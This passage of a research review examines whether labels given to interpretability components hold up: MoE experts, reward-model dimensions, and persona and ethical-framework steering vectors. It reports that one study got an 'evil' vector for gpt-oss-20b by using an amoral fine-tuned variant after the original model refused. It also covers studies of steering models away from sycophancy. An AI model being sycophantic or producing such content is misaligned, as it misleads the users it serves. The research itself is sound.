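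The score doesn't compare the domain with others, so a general-purpose expert that handles important tokens everywhere could rank first for mathematics, biology and law. The main test also doesn't compare the results with those from boosting a random expert. Do and colleagues' more detailed results for biology on gpt-oss-20b are mixed. Multiplying the weights of 20 "biology" experts by 5 raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, but multiplying them by 0.1 also raised it, to 77.0%. If these were the model's biology specialists, weakening them should have lowered accuracy. Boosting only the five or ten highest-scoring experts lowered accuracy to about 73%. The method is a useful way to adjust a router, but the label "biology" does little to explain why it works.

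In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) asked whether routing statistics can predict how much removing an expert matters. They tested four statistics: how often the router picks an expert, its average weight when picked, the size of its activations, and how much those vary. They tested each statistic on five layers in each of three models, and sampled 200 token positions for each of the 60 combinations. At every position they removed the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic, restored it, and then removed the one that ranked lowest. If the statistic measured importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should have hurt next-token prediction more.

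None of the 60 combinations passed their tests. The average difference was always less than 0.23 standard deviations, and its sign varied between layers. As a control, they ranked experts by the router's weight on the token being tested. This ranking predicted importance in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect of 0.231 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.37), so the method can detect an effect of that size.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper suggests. In Qwen's last layer, the variation in an expert's activations had an interval of 0.08 to 0.36, almost the same as the control's. The paper discards this result because a second statistical test did not support it. Small effects may therefore exist, but these results provide no way to identify an important expert from its routing record.

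Most single experts also mattered very little. In the first ten layers of OLMoE, removing seven of a token's eight experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083, or a drop of about 8% in the probability of the correct next token. In the last layer, the drop was about 35%.

The router's choices are not always good, either. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, compared the experts that the router picked with other sets of the same size. The router chose well on tokens that the model predicted confidently, but its choices did not indicate which experts would help on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning. So an expert that often receives difficult mathematics may not be the best one for it.

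### Experts with a known right answer

In all these studies, nobody knows what the experts' labels should be. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) get around this by training small models on text with obvious divisions. They use equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Their standard model has 32 experts and uses four per token, so each language can have four experts to itself.

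They also built a reference router that enforces this division by sending tokens that clearly belong to one language to that language's experts. It leaves the model to route the rest, such as digits and punctuation. The model predicted text best when the reference router assigned about half of the tokens, and it then did better than with any learned router they tried. Forcing every token to follow its language gave the worst results. So even in a corpus designed around eight domains, the ideal expert specializes in a domain for only some of its tokens.

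To see how close a learned router comes, they calculate its purity,

(1/E) Σᵢ (largest share of expert i's tokens from one language),

over the E experts, counting only the tokens that clearly belong to a language. Purity is 1 if every expert serves a single language, and 1/8 if every expert gets an even mixture.

In 98 training runs, purity depended heavily on how many texts the load balancing covered at once. If the router has to balance its experts within a single Thai article, it must send Thai to all of them. If it only has to balance them over 64 texts in several languages, experts can specialize and still process equal amounts of text. This supports Lasy and colleagues' second argument, and it means an expert's claim to a label like "Thai" can depend on a training setting.

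Falke and colleagues built the testbed to compare ways of training routers, but it would also be a good test for labelers. A labeler should write "Thai" for an expert that gets only Thai and should not name a single language for one that gets an even mixture. The task would be easy because each language has its own script, so a labeler could identify the language from the tokens. A harder version would use subjects that share a vocabulary, such as medicine and veterinary science.

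Purity describes only which tokens go to an expert. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) also tests the effect of removing an expert's part of the output, using an artificial task in which the data is generated by a hidden cause that the researchers know. It measures how much the choice of experts reveals about the cause, and whether the removal harms predictions for a single cause or for many. An expert could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

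### Grain and fact

Much of the argument about experts is over how broad a category a label should name. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at the neurons inside the experts of six models and selected the 6.25% that contributed most in each domain, such as medicine or code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. The overlap expected by chance is about 6%.

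Neurons that were on the list for only one domain were concentrated in certain experts. For a typical domain, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of these neurons, and the router tended to favor those experts on that domain's texts. But the same experts also contained neurons for other domains, so an expert can get more medical text than most without being "the medical expert". Lasy and colleagues respond similarly to studies that found experts for particular languages, arguing that such an expert helps process Spanish, for example, but Spanish may be a small fraction of what it processes.

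Herbst and colleagues' main argument for experts specializing in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects also depends partly on how finely they divided the vocabulary. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters and measured how far the tokens that each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. The difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, but splitting clusters more finely tends to increase this measure for any expert. Even a real biology expert would score higher with 5,000 clusters, unless it promoted all biology words in the same proportions as the rest of the layer.

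Herbst and colleagues' tests used only peaks in an expert's activity, so they cannot show whether one short phrase can predict most of that activity. Lasy and colleagues tested ordinary activity, and short labels did poorly in both of their models. A phrase like "closing brackets in LaTeX" may still accurately describe an expert's strongest activity.

The studies also disagree about whether the router sends different subjects to different experts, even in the same model. In Qwen3-30B, Wang, Xu and colleagues found that two domains typically shared at least seven of their top eight experts, while Zhou and colleagues found that the experts associated with a domain received a share of its tokens 26 percentage points higher than their share of other domains' tokens. The first study looked at the last token of exam questions, and the second at whole documents that included code and Chinese. Zhou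 and colleagues also found that multiple-choice and free-form texts on the same subject shared only about 35% of their most important neurons, so the exam format could account for much of the apparent committee of shared experts. Repeating the committee analysis on every token of the same questions would show how much of it the format explains.

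## Do the labels on dimensions of a reward model hold up?

A false label on a reward dimension can do harm outside the reward model, because developers train chat models on the reward model's scores. A developer might give more weight to a dimension labeled "prefers concise answers" to make a chat model more concise. If the dimension actually rewards omitting information, users will get incomplete answers.

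### Where the dimensions and their labels come from

Some dimensions are named before they are fitted, like the five scores in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings to examine existing reward models. Its benchmark, MRMBench, freezes a reward model and trains a small classifier on its activations for each of six properties, including correctness and verbosity. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a language model choose the names too. The model writes reasons for choosing one option over another and condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "Emotional Depth" for movies. It then judges which options have more of each property, and the researchers fit a direction to those judgments.

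Other dimensions have no names after training. Shenfeld and colleagues learned theirs from many users' choices and had GPT-4 compare the extremes of each dimension, then used a second prompt to shorten its reply to the form "X vs. Y". Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, used 550,000 pairs of answers without separating them by user. They subtracted each rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's and used the principal components of the differences as reward dimensions. They linked a component to an attribute such as humor if it was the best at picking the preferred answer in test pairs about that attribute.

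*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) computes the reward as a weighted sum of SAE features, r = Σ wᵢzᵢ, so each feature is a small reward dimension. GPT-4o labels the features from texts that activate them. *SparseRM* (2025) takes its labels from Neuronpedia. Of the ten features it found most prominent for judging truthfulness, four concern the correctness of statements, but another is labeled "Concluding or summarizing statements".

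A label can also describe when a component is active without describing which answers it rewards. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) divides a reward model into 20 experts and labels each one based on the 20 prompts with the largest routing weights for it. One label is about people asking for advice on a personal or professional challenge, but it doesn't indicate which answers the expert rewards.

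### Why choices don't fix the axes

Replacing conciseness and formality with their sum and difference, as in the earlier example, is only one of many changes that leave every predicted choice the same. Write user u's reward for an answer as w · φ, where φ is the list of dimension scores and w is the user's list of weights. Take any matrix A that has an inverse, replace the scores with Aφ, and replace the weights with (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The new reward is

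((A⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Aφ) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = w · φ.

Since predicted choices depend only on rewards, no amount of choice data can distinguish φ from Aφ.

Suppose Ana cares only about brevity (b) and Ben only about formality (f). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new dimensions s = (b + f)/√2 and t = (b − f)/√2.

| | Brief | Formal | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Answer Y | 1 | 2 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
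| Ana's weights | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ben's weights | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

On either pair of axes, Ana's rewards are 3 for X and 1 for Y, and Ben's are 1 for X and 2 for Y. A labeler that saw the extremes of s would write something like "brief and formal vs. long and casual". That label would describe s truly, even though neither user cares about the combination.

A change that isn't a rotation can make a correct label misleading, because what a weight on one dimension means depends on the other dimensions. If we leave the formality dimension, f, unchanged but replace brevity, b, with m = b + f, Ana's reward, b, is written as m − f. Her weight on formality is now −1, so anyone reading the weights would conclude that she dislikes formal answers, when she is indifferent to them.

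Enough choices do determine each user's total reward. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret only whole reward directions, one for the population and one for each user. They point out that a suitable A can give a single dimension any similarity to a concept without changing any prediction. Choices can therefore support the claim that Ana prefers brief answers, but not the claim that brevity is one of the basic dimensions along which users differ.

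Researchers can still test the label on a particular dimension. After training, the dimension gives every answer a definite score, so if the label is "brevity", they can check whether shorter answers score higher.

### Assumptions that pick out axes

The principal components that Shenfeld and colleagues chose as their axes depend on which answers happen to be in the data. Suppose brevity and formality have equal variance and a correlation of ρ. Their covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere, and its principal components are s ("brief and formal") and t ("brief and casual"), with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. This holds for any nonzero ρ, so the method will return s and t even if brief answers are only slightly more formal than long ones. Real dimensions seldom vary equally, which makes the rotation away from brevity and formality smaller.

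The components that Luo and colleagues use hardly depend on preferences. They come from zzᵀ, where z is the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer, and reversing the choice turns z into −z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged. Luo and colleagues derive a connection between principal components and preference learning, but they assume that the differences average to zero. A linear Bradley–Terry model learns first from this average. When it is zero, the slope of their objective at w = 0 is E[z]/2 = 0, and because the objective has a single peak, the best weight vector is zero. The components describe how answers differ, but finding out which differences people care about takes further data.

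LoRe, an earlier method that Eldagla and colleagues compare with their own, requires each user's weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. This rules out the 45-degree turn, since Ben would need a weight of −0.71, but other changes of dimensions are still possible. For example, if every user puts between 30% and 70% of their weight on brevity, then "70% brief and 30% formal" and "30% brief and 70% formal" would work equally well as the two dimensions. The rule also prevents the model from representing two users who want opposite things unless each has their own dimension.

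Researchers can also ask people for more than a choice. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (July 2026), Drago, Mussi and colleagues let a person call two options equal or incomparable. Let δᵢ be the first option's lead on objective i, and δ̄ the average lead. The probability of each response is proportional to e raised to that response's score.

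| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| The first is better | Σδᵢ / 2 |
| The second is better | −Σδᵢ / 2 |
| They are equal | α |
| They are incomparable | γ√(Σ(δᵢ − δ̄)²) + β |

The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the person gives the last two responses. In the example with Ana and Ben, answer X leads Y by 2 on brevity and trails it by 1 on formality. With γ = 1 and the other constants near zero, a person who cares about both qualities would call the answers incomparable about 72% of the time. On the turned axes, X leads on both s and t, so the model predicts that the person would call them incomparable only 34% of the time. These responses can therefore distinguish the two pairs of axes.

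Drago and colleagues prove that with two objectives, such data determine the objectives up to swapping them and an unknown scale, γ, for the conflict between them. A wrong value of γ can make a label inaccurate. If researchers fix γ at twice its true value, the learned "brief" objective is 75% brief and 25% formal. With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations leave the probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only the sum of the leads and their spread. For example, leads of (1, 0, −1) and (1.15, −0.58, −0.58) have the same sum and spread, apart from rounding.

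The proof also assumes that researchers know the number of objectives, that the objectives are linear functions of known features of the options, and that the comparisons are varied enough. It further assumes that people respond as the formula describes, but real people may also say "incomparable" when a question confuses them. Drago and colleagues illustrate the result in a simple grid world, so we don't yet know how well it works for chatbot answers.

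### A full test of "prefers concise answers"

Suppose a labeler has labeled a dimension "conciseness". Its obvious rivals are "fewer words", "less content", "less hedging" and "less formatting". A tester can't build pairs of answers that differ only in conciseness, because conciseness is a relation between content and length and changes only if at least one of them does. The tester can instead use several kinds of edit for which the rival labels imply different changes in the score. The results in the last column are illustrative and are given in standard deviations of the dimension's score.

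| Edit | Concise | Fewer words | Less content | Less hedging | Less formatting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut filler, keep every fact | + | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Cut a fact the user needs | 0 or − | + | + | 0 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Replace filler with useful facts, same length | + | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Make hedged claims firm, same length | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | 0 | 0.0 |
| Turn bullet points into prose, same words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | +0.4 |

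A tester who stopped after the first edit would have accepted the label. The next two edits distinguish "concise" from "fewer words", and both results fit "fewer words" better. Together with the last row, they suggest a label like "short answers with little formatting".

The result may depend on which language model writes the edits. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting texts for six concepts from identical prompts, then computed a direction for each concept from each model's texts. The average cosine similarity between the two models' directions was 0.67, compared with about 0.95 between two halves of one model's texts. For "repetition", the similarity between the two models' directions was −0.25, so the directions were partly opposite, though both sets of texts looked correct. A test that uses one model's edits could therefore give a clear, repeatable result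 that another model's edits would reverse. It is safer to use at least two models and have people check a sample of the edits.

The next step is to predict users' choices on new pairs. Suppose, again for illustration, that a user's earlier choices imply a weight of 1.5 on this dimension. If the other dimensions stay the same, the user should prefer the answer without filler in one pair with probability σ(1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.79, and the answer with a missing fact in the other with probability σ(1.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.74. If such users choose the incomplete answer only 30% of the time, the label "prefers concise answers" describes the users but not the dimension.

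Checking the labels also means testing how well simpler features, such as word count, predict the choices. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people from five countries. Word count predicted 50.8% of 66,540 held-out choices, so always picking the shorter answer, or always the longer one, would do little better than guessing. Length may still matter to individuals, because the preferences of people who like short answers and people who like long ones could cancel out.

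Held-out choices can't expose a flaw that the training and test pairs share. In the code released with LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues found that the preferred answers were plain text, while the rejected ones were formatted as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks. The learned dimensions all converged on the direction that detected this formatting, and held-out accuracy was about 0.98. After they fixed the code, it fell to about 0.59. A labeler might well have found a plausible label for one of those dimensions, and the near-perfect predictions would have seemed to confirm it. Testing on pairs edited to have the same formatting on both sides would have revealed the problem.

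A developer can test the effect claim by raising the dimension's weight. One way to do this without further training is to generate 16 answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest r + cφⱼ, where r is the ordinary reward, φⱼ is the dimension's score and c is the extra weight. Suppose raising c from 0 to 2 shortens the average answer from 180 words to 90, but also reduces the necessary facts it includes from five to three. The dimension then makes answers shorter without making them concise. The developer should also raise another dimension by an equivalent amount for comparison, since selecting for any extreme score will change the answers somehow. Training a chat model on the new reward is a harder test, because it can produce kinds of answers that don't appear among the 16 samples.

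The use claim is about the original weights. To test it, a researcher can remove the dimension and count how many of the reward model's verdicts change. But for dimensions learned only from choices, the count depends on the arbitrary choice of axes. For example, removing "formal" changes Ana's rewards if the other dimension is b + f, but not if it is b.

### What researchers have checked

None of the studies described here ran this whole sequence. The table lists the main evidence from five of them and what each left out.

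| Study | Evidence for the labels | Tests omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Some labels match attributes built into the data | Scoring the labels on new answers; rivals; changing one weight |
| Luo and colleagues | The best component for each attribute | Specificity; changing one weight |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Planted preferences; comparison with random directions; a length control | Edited answers for rival labels; training a chat model |
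| Zhang and colleagues | Example texts; changing one feature's weight | Scoring the labels on new answers; rivals; training a chat model |
| Huo and colleagues | Classifiers tested on new answers | Changing one dimension; a control for overall quality |

Shenfeld and colleagues could compare their labels with known attributes because they had built the data. GPT-4o played 84 users, each with two traits from a list that included formal, humorous and concise, and also wrote answers meant to show those traits. The method recovered some of the seven underlying attributes. But the attribute behind "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness" was called "length" and ran from "verbose" to "concise", so this comparison doesn't distinguish conciseness from a low word count.

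They also ran a study in which 28 volunteers preferred personalized answers to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time. This is good evidence that the users' total rewards are accurate, but it isn't evidence that the labels are true, because the totals would be the same whichever axes were used.

Real users may not differ along the dimensions that simulated ones do. PRISM contains choices by people in 75 countries, but few of them judged the same answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the participants. Eldagla and colleagues used the real choices of 1,029 PRISM participants and of 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. Setting every personal part to zero changed held-out accuracy in Community Alignment by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the personal parts gave no reliable benefit in PRISM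 either. In these datasets, a label for how individuals differ would not have described any measurable difference.

The method could find personal preferences when they existed. Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users with known and often opposite tastes. On one split of the data, each user's own learned direction predicted 91% of held-out choices, compared with 52% for a single direction shared by everyone. But when they varied how different the invented users were, about half of the learned directions were closer to another user's true direction than to that of their own user, so good predictions don't guarantee that a learned direction is the right one to label.

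The shared direction was also more similar to seven of 11 named concepts than chance would explain. These seven matches aren't separate findings, because the concepts overlap. The directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine similarity of 0.98, and by one measure the 11 concepts amounted to only about three and a half independent ones.

The components found by Luo and colleagues have a similar problem with specificity. In the smaller of their two reward models, component 9 was the best of 100 at predicting preferences about humor, with 96% accuracy. Luck can't explain this result, since the best of 100 components guessing at random would get about 64% on a test of 85 pairs. But component 9 also tied for the best on user-friendliness, so "humor" doesn't fully describe it. Similarly, component 12 was the best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity.

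Random directions also did surprisingly well. For each attribute, Luo and colleagues used five example choices to weight 100 dimensions. On humor, the principal components reached 97.5%, one set of random directions reached 90.7%, and an ordinary single-score reward model reached 69.0%. Much of the improvement therefore came from combining many directions, whether or not each one meant anything. Luo and colleagues acknowledge they did not examine every component by hand.

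Some of the labels that Zhang and colleagues publish fit their own examples poorly. The examples for a feature labeled "Ethical considerations" include a stock offer to answer further questions. Those for "Derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about tourists in a bar and advice on using aliases. GPT-4o still reported no significant deviations from either theme.

Zhang and colleagues then picked the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant k. Rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, while those for all other answers hardly changed as a group. This is less of a causal test than it seems, because the new reward is

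r′ = r + (k − 1)wᵢzᵢ.

If the feature's weight is positive and k is above 1, the reward must rise wherever the feature is active and stay the same everywhere else. The experiment therefore shows where the feature is active, which could have been measured without changing anything. The comparison group also mixed bad answers to safety questions with answers on other subjects, so it could hide a rise in reward for the bad safety answers.

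The classifiers that Huo and colleagues trained detect properties in a reward model's activations, but the model may not reward those properties. The reward is the dot product of the activations with a fixed direction, so a property stored at right angles to that direction doesn't affect the reward. Some of the scores may not reflect the activations either. Five reward models of different sizes all scored exactly 90.9% on the easy version of the complexity test. If about 91% of the test answers were "basic", a classifier could get that score by always answering "basic".

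Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a chat model. For all six properties, the reward models' scores had correlations above 0.8 with the resulting chat models' win rates. But a reward model trained on more data probably improves in most respects at once. The verbosity score would support its label only if it predicted changes in verbosity better than the other five scores do.

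Two studies include human participants in their tests. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* uses a method from Movva and colleagues to measure how well each description fits its expert's routing, and also asks people whether the routing patterns are coherent. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran preregistered experiments on moral dilemmas and movies, with about 450 participants in each. Predictions based on their ten named dimensions were more accurate than predictions based on random ones. This result supports the ten as a group but not any single label, because rotating the dimensions within the space they span would give exactly the same predictions.

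Another part of these experiments does provide evidence about the labels. After each choice, participants saw a written description of what the model had inferred about them and could correct it. Each correction changed the model's estimate for the dimension with the matching label. Using the corrections could make predictions of later choices even more accurate, which would be hard to explain if the labels were attached to the wrong directions. However, the participants did not judge chatbot answers, where the named dimensions covered only about 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, movies and wines.

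## Do persona vectors carry the traits they are named after?

Researchers name a persona vector before they build it, so the main question about its label is whether the texts used to build it differed only in the named trait.

### From a description to a vector

Most recent studies follow a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown used it for 36 traits of writing style in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a short definition of each trait, such as "formal tone". Claude then wrote a set of instructions to show the trait, a set of instructions to avoid it, and everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee.

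The model they wanted to steer then answered the questions under both sets of instructions. It had to write the answers itself because the vector comes from its own activations. The researchers screened the answers with a judge, then averaged each group's activations at one layer over all the tokens of each answer. The vector is the difference between the two averages. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the same method to 240 traits, with five pairs of opposed prompts and 2,400 answers on each side for every trait.

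To steer with the vector, researchers also have to choose a layer and a strength. Subbiah and colleagues tried two layers and a range of strengths on five questions, and chose the combination with the highest trait score among those that kept the text coherent. This procedure favors combinations that strongly affect the named trait, even if the vector also changes other things.

Researchers usually check whether steering with a persona vector raises the judge's trait score, and whether the projection (the dot product of the activations with the vector) is higher when the model shows the trait. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses projection onto persona vectors as a personality test. The vectors represent the Big Five, the broad traits many psychologists use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness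 and neuroticism.

A vector that mixes several traits can pass both checks. If the "formal" answers were also longer and more cautious, steering would change all three properties, and a judge that scored only formality would report a success.

### A rival vector as the control

Comparing a vector with one for a competing trait can show what else the first vector contains. Weilun Xu and Zipeng Sun did this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (October 2026), using what they call the competing-target test.

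They chose two schools of ethics. Kantian deontology asks whether the rule behind an act is acceptable, while act utilitarianism asks only how much the act adds to overall well-being. Both might rule out deceiving a friend, deontology because the lie would use the friend as a means and utilitarianism because it would do more harm than good, but the two schools differ on a lie that saves a life.

Xu and Sun built vectors for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. Each model read 64 moral dilemmas, either with a neutral request to decide and give reasons or with a request to apply one of the two frameworks, which the prompt defined. A framework's vector is the average difference between the model's activations when asked to apply that framework and its activations under the neutral request, taken at the last token of the prompt in layer 20 of 32. Two other ways of computing the vectors gave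 nearly the same directions.

The models then answered eight new dilemmas. A language model scored every answer for both frameworks on three criteria: whether the answer used the framework's standard, applied it to the situation, and supported the conclusion with it. Each criterion was worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and dividing the total by six gives a score Y between 0 and 1. The specificity of each vector is

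Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Spec(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K),

where Y_K(v_U), for example, is the Kantian score of an answer steered with the utilitarian vector. The test uses the average of the two.

Suppose unsteered answers score 0.50 on both frameworks. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.70 and the utilitarian score to 0.66, while the utilitarian vector raises both to 0.68. Each vector raises its own score by about 0.2, so an ordinary steering check would support both labels. But Spec(K) is only 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02, and Spec(U) is 0.68 − 0.66 = 0.02. Comparing the vectors with random ones wouldn't reveal how similar their effects are, because a random vector lacks whatever the two requests have in common.

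Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, or about 0.083, which is half a point on the six-point rubric. They counted a setting as below this margin only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its specificity was below 1/12 and a second statistical test agreed, so a merely noisy result didn't count as evidence that specificity was absent.

They also tested ordinary prompts to check that the scores could distinguish the frameworks. They measured each prompt's selectivity, which is the change in the requested framework's score minus the change in the other's. The average selectivity of two rival vectors equals their average specificity, so the table's rows are comparable. "Natural size" is the length of the average difference between the activations with and without the special instruction.

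| Average selectivity or specificity | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the framework | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Framework vectors, main experiment (highest upper bound) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Framework vectors, twice natural size | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Prompt that names the tone | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tone vectors, twice natural size | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Prompting separated the frameworks by three quarters of a point to almost a full point. In the main experiment, no vector reached the margin in any model. At the lower of two strengths, Llama and OLMo each wrote exactly the same answer with the Kantian vector as with the utilitarian vector in about a fifth of cases. These answers almost never matched the ones the models gave without steering. This shows, without relying on a judge, that the two vectors had the same effect in those cases.

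In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating. Without steering, OLMo recommended talking to the student and following school policy, and its answer scored 0.83 on both frameworks. When the prompt asked for Kantian reasons, the scores became 1.00 and 0. Steering with either vector left both scores at 0.83 and hardly changed the wording.

That example also points to a weakness of the main experiment. Its strongest push was only a sixth to a half of natural size, and the vectors usually changed the scores very little. A vector with almost no effect can't separate two frameworks, whatever it represents. The later experiments with larger pushes are therefore better evidence against the labels, although some of their results were too uncertain to classify.

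At these larger sizes, two pairs of framework vectors passed the margin, both in OLMo. In each pair, the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score. The pairs passed only because the Kantian vector lowered it further, so the label "utilitarian" was no more accurate in them than in the pairs that failed.

Some vectors can pass this test. Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone from prompts that simply named the tone, and each vector moved answers toward its own tone. At twice their natural size, both passed in all three models.

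### What the two vectors have in common

To see why the tones separated and the frameworks didn't, split each framework vector into a shared part s and a specific part d:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d,

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, the squared length of d is (1 − c)/2. The cosine was 0.85 to 0.90 for the framework vectors, so the specific part makes up only 5% to 8% of the squared length. For the tone vectors it was 0.2 to 0.5, which by the same formula gives 25% to 40%, if the two are about equally long.

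Xu and Sun also investigated what the shared part represents. It pointed in a similar direction to the change caused by a request to apply an unnamed ethical framework, and was less similar to the change caused by an unrelated paragraph as long as the definitions. Three other ethical theories shared it. Even requests for an economic and a legal perspective had a shared part, and its cosine similarity to the ethical one was about 0.7. "Apply some framework" therefore seems a better label for most of the Kantian vector than "Kantian" or "ethical".

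One remedy is to steer with only the specific part of the vector. At its natural size, this part recovered about 10% of the selectivity of prompting. Scaling it up recovered 25% to 40% before the quality of the answers fell too far.

This remedy is close to the usual recipe for persona vectors, which subtracts the model's activations under one instruction from its activations under the opposite instruction. If both instructions ask the model to adopt some character, the effect of that request largely cancels. Xu and Sun compared each framework with a neutral request, so the effect remained, and their figure of 5% to 8% shouldn't be applied to persona vectors in general. But opposed instructions can still leave other traits in the vector. If the evil answers are also ruder than the kind ones, the vector will include rudeness. Finding out how much this matters would take a comparison with a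 vector for rudeness.

The frameworks may also be harder to steer from a single token position. In another test, Xu and Sun replaced the activations of the last prompt token at every layer with those from a framework prompt. The model's next-token prediction then matched the one the framework prompt would have produced, but its full answer showed at most a tenth of the selectivity achieved by prompting. The model seems to draw on the instruction's own tokens as it writes, which an edit to a later token can't replace.

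The study also covers only two ethical theories and three fairly small models, with eight dilemmas for most tests and 32 for the main setting. All the texts were in English. No people rated the answers. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the same verdicts on the frameworks but agreed only weakly with the first judge about how Kantian an answer was (correlations of 0.22 to 0.34). The disagreement matters less for the comparison with prompting, where the differences were very large.

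### Fifty-three traits

Xu and Sun tested two labels closely. Winston Zeng, Ali Emami and Jinho Choi ran the ordinary steering check on 53 labels in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (July 2026). The labels cover 17 traits of clinicians, such as empathy and premature reassurance, 19 general traits, eight traits of elementary school teachers, and nine of AI agents. They steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b at several layers and sorted the traits by a judge's scores from 0 to 100.

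| Category | Score without steering | Average gain from steering | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less | 1 | 5 |

The count for gpt-oss-20b leaves out "evil", because the model refused to write the answers needed to build the vector.

About half the traits were natural, including all nine agent traits in both models. When a model already shows a trait strongly, there is little room to increase it, so a small gain neither supports nor undermines the label. Pushing in the opposite direction would test these vectors better, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this systematically.

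For the steerable traits, a gain supports the claim that the vector has an effect, but not that the effect is specific to the named trait. The largest gains in Qwen were for traits such as hyperbolic, impolite and hallucinating, which all depart from a chat model's usual manner. Their vectors might share a large "unlike the assistant" component, just as the ethical vectors share a request. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the controls that would separate specific from general effects, such as random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels. They also used gpt-oss-20b as both a test model and the judge, so it graded its own answers.

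Zeng and colleagues did find a way to steer gpt-oss-20b toward "evil". A public variant of the model, fine-tuned to be amoral, would write the evil answers, so they built the vector from its activations. In the original model, this vector raised the average evil score to about 62 at the best setting. The vector transfers between the two models, but this doesn't mean that the original has a single direction for evil, and they don't claim that it does.

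Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of general traits. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one trait dominated, and in 40 both scores fell by more than 20 points. Both traits were steerable in all 40 of those failures. The traits may conflict, or some of the pairs may have received too much steering, since each vector was at full strength and the combined push was usually larger than either one alone. Testing the pairs again at a fixed total strength would help to distinguish these explanations.

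### Different vectors, same behavior

Braun's differently worded training prompts produced different vectors that steered about equally well. Even a vector built for another purpose can have much the same effect as a purpose-built one. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took the Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge role vectors from the library released with *The Assistant Axis*. Each is the difference between a model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant, and none was built with data about sycophancy.

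The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user gives an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. Kelkar and colleagues measured sycophancy as

log p(answer that agrees with the user) − log p(other answer).

They compared the role vectors with a vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. On average, the three roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the purpose-built vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Yet every role vector they tested had a cosine similarity between -0.17 and 0.17 with the purpose-built vector.

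The 98% figure needs some qualification. Random vectors of the same length produced about 40% of the roles' average reduction in Qwen, so part of the effect probably came from disturbing the model, whatever the vector's direction. The figure is also based on probabilities rather than choices. The Judge vector cut the share of sycophantic choices in Qwen by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the purpose-built vector.

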